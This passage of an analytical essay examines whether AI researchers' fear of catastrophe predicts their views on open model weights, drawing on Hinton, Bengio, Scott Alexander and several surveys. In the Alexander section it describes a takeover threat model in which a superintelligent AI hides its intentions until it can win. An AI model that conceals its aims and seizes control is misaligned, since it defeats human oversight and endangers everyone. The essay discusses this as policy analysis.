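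Hinton's call for a ban is an earlier statement and may not be his current view. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that he compared open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. He also thought it was no longer feasible to slow the spread of AI worldwide, because the economic incentives were too strong. His comparison presupposes that release greatly increases the danger, a premise that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

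Bengio is harder to classify. In his talk he welcomed that open weights share power, but warned that users can remove the safeguards of models with dangerous capabilities. His profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Yoshua Bengio*, lists a September 2025 paper on 16 technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The paper argues for more openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights. Fortune (2026) reported in January that new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" about a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks.

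Other people don't fit either group. In July, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Jeremy Howard supports the ATOM Project, the campaign for American open models, but that doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

These are all prominent people who chose to speak. Their views show that most of the combinations exist, but not how common each one is.

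### Scott Alexander's case for neutrality

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries that a superintelligent AI could take over the world, but in August 2026 he said he was neutral on open weights. Although he is a commentator rather than an AI researcher, his argument shows in unusual detail how someone can hold both positions.

He begins with the risk of AI takeover. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share human aims, so he rejects the view that large companies have the problem under control and hobbyists with open-weight models will undo their work. If the companies did solve it, their models would still be about six months ahead of the best open ones, and could warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare a defence.

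Human misuse troubles him more, and his argument about it is mainly political. He thinks societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, often too strongly, after the first one. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only when waiting for a first disaster would be too late. In his view, AI takeover meets that test because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win, but hacking doesn't because governments would step in after some billions of dollars of damage.

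He applies the same test to bioterrorism. In Wikipedia's list, the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects an early AI-assisted attack to kill very few people and provoke a ban. He thinks fighting open weights before then would use up political support that campaigners need to address the takeover risk, and would probably fail. He also thinks open weights could keep people from depending on a few corporations, and that their supporters deserve a chance to be proved right.

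Alexander admits that bioterrorism may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes in time to serve as a warning. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose serious attempts happen at random once every two years on average, and AI takes six months to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of at least one attempt in those six months is

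1 − e^(−0.5/2) ≈ 22%.

Both inputs are invented. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. He also thinks hacking would do enough damage to alarm governments, but that only helps if those governments also restrict models that are dangerous in biology.

A ban also cannot recall copies that people already have, so his plan works only if the models public at the time of the warning remain far less dangerous than later ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to doubt this, since users can make a model more capable after its release. And an American ban would leave foreign developers free to publish. Still, his reasoning about takeover is fairly independent of these problems, and it shows that a person can fear extinction without making open weights a priority.

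He adds that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral and that he knows of none that makes open weights central to its campaigning, though this is his impression rather than a count. Some have proposed policies that would end open weights, but they present this as a side effect. Some worried organisations have set demanding conditions. For example, MIRI asked developers in 2024 to publish weights only when confident of avoiding catastrophe.

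### What the 2019 survey can show

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They asked 284 of their respondents how familiar they were with AI safety research and how much priority it should have, then compared the answers with two opinions about publication.

Both familiarity and priority predicted support for pre-publication review. On a scale from −2 to 2, support rose by 0.15 for each unit of familiarity and by 0.26 for each unit of priority. If a unit is one point on the questions' five-point scales, support would be about 0.6 higher at the top of the familiarity scale than at the bottom, and about 1.0 higher for priority. These differences are noticeable and unlikely to be due to chance.

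But someone can support review without opposing open weights, since a review can end in full publication. When Zhang and colleagues tested views on sharing research, neither familiarity nor priority made a significant difference (estimates of −0.04 and 0.02 per unit, on a scale from 0 to 5).

That result might seem to show that worried researchers are just as keen to share models as everyone else. It is much weaker than that, because the test did not look at trained models separately. It used the average of the three aspects, out of seven, that each respondent had rated. Suppose familiarity with AI safety affected opinions about trained models and nothing else. About three-sevenths of respondents rated trained models, and for them that rating was a third of the average, so only

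3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7

of the effect would appear in the result. The 95% margin of error for familiarity extends down to about −0.10. Multiplied by seven, this is −0.7, so each unit of familiarity could lower support for sharing trained models by as much as 0.7 points without contradicting the published figures.

Academics rated sharing trained models 3.54 on average, and industry researchers rated it 3.05. The two groups rated sharing high-level methods almost the same, at 4.81 and 4.80. Zhang and colleagues did not find the sector differences significant, but the pattern shows how an average over several aspects of research could hide a real disagreement about one of them.

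A test using only the ratings of trained models would have been possible but imprecise, because just 143 people gave those ratings and probably about 100 of them also answered the questions about AI safety.

The priority respondents gave to "AI safety" was also a poor measure of their fear of catastrophe. The questionnaire defined the term as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Someone who wanted more work on making self-driving cars reliable in snow could have given it the highest priority. The questionnaire also gave making algorithms easier to interpret as an example, and researchers who do that work often need access to model weights.

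### Belief in AGI and the wish for speed

The UCL survey offers a different kind of clue. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. They then compared believers with non-believers on other questions:

- 5% of believers named existential risk or alignment (making AI share human values) as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of non-believers.
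- 2% of believers named hype, compared with 10% of non-believers.
- Believers were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Tech Brew reported that believers were also more likely to see more benefits than risks overall.

The results don't show that the people most afraid of extinction want AI developed quickly. If believers made up the same share of the 3,718 people who described a worry, there were about 1,900 of them, and only about 95 named existential risk or alignment. All 95 could have wanted development to slow down, and the support for faster development could have come entirely from the other 1,800.

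The results fit the simpler explanation that people who expect very powerful AI expect larger effects of every kind. Some of them are frightened and many more are excited. Views on speed also differ from views on release, since a researcher could want rapid progress with models kept private, or slow progress with every model published.

### Why group averages cannot settle it

The same problem affects comparisons between universities and companies. The figures below are invented. Imagine a survey of 100 university researchers and 100 company researchers that asks each person about both catastrophe and open weights:

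| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about catastrophe | 40 | 20 |
| Support open weights | 60 | 50 |
| Supporters among the highly concerned | 10 of 40 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Supporters among everyone else | 50 of 60 (83%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

In both groups, the highly concerned are much less likely to support open weights, as the bottom rows show. The top two rows alone would suggest the opposite, because university researchers as a group are both more concerned and more supportive of openness.

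The top rows would be the same if every concerned researcher supported openness. The remaining supporters would then be 20 of the other 60 people at universities and 30 of the other 80 at companies. The totals for each group are compatible with both possibilities, and would be even in a larger sample, so distinguishing between them requires individual researchers' answers.

### The table nobody seems to have published

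What is needed is a cross-tabulation, a table that counts how many people gave each combination of answers. Surveyors would put four questions to the same people:

1. How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe by a given date?
2. Should developers publish the weights of a model with specified capabilities, publish them only after it passes safety tests, or keep them private?
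3. Would publishing those weights raise the chance of catastrophe, lower it or make no difference?
4. How far do you trust the organisations that would otherwise control the model?

The rows of the table would group people by their answer to the likelihood question, and the columns would show what they wanted developers to do. If 70% of people who put the risk below 1% chose publication, but only 30% of those who put it at 10% or more did, concern would predict views on release well. The last two questions would help explain the result. If the argument at the start of this section describes how researchers think, concern should predict support for restriction mainly among people who believe release adds to the danger and who trust the alternative.

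A survey of 1,000 respondents, split evenly between high and low concern about risk, would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points in support for open release. The UCL team and AI Impacts have both had larger samples.

No known survey of AI researchers has published a table comparing beliefs about risk with views on release. The UCL questionnaire covered both risk and open-source models, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how answers on the two relate. They compared respondents' worries by gender, sector, belief in AGI, attitude to the public and optimism. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says in its summary that optimists and pessimists in the survey held different views on AI, but does not specify whether they differed on openness. The team could probably produce a rough table from its existing data, though its question did not define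 "open-source".

Related work shows that this analysis is practical. Grace and colleagues linked individuals' answers and found that many people who expected good outcomes overall still assigned a non-negligible probability to extinction. Severin Field's 2025 survey mapped the correlations between beliefs. Experts rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and Field connected two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. The same design could easily include a statement about publishing model weights.

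A correlation between beliefs about risk and views on release would not show which came first. Fear of catastrophe may turn researchers against open release, but people who depend on open models may also be slower to accept that these models are dangerous, and people who work for closed developers may be quicker to accept it. Survey teams could investigate this by questioning the same researchers again after a major release or incident to see which opinion changed first.
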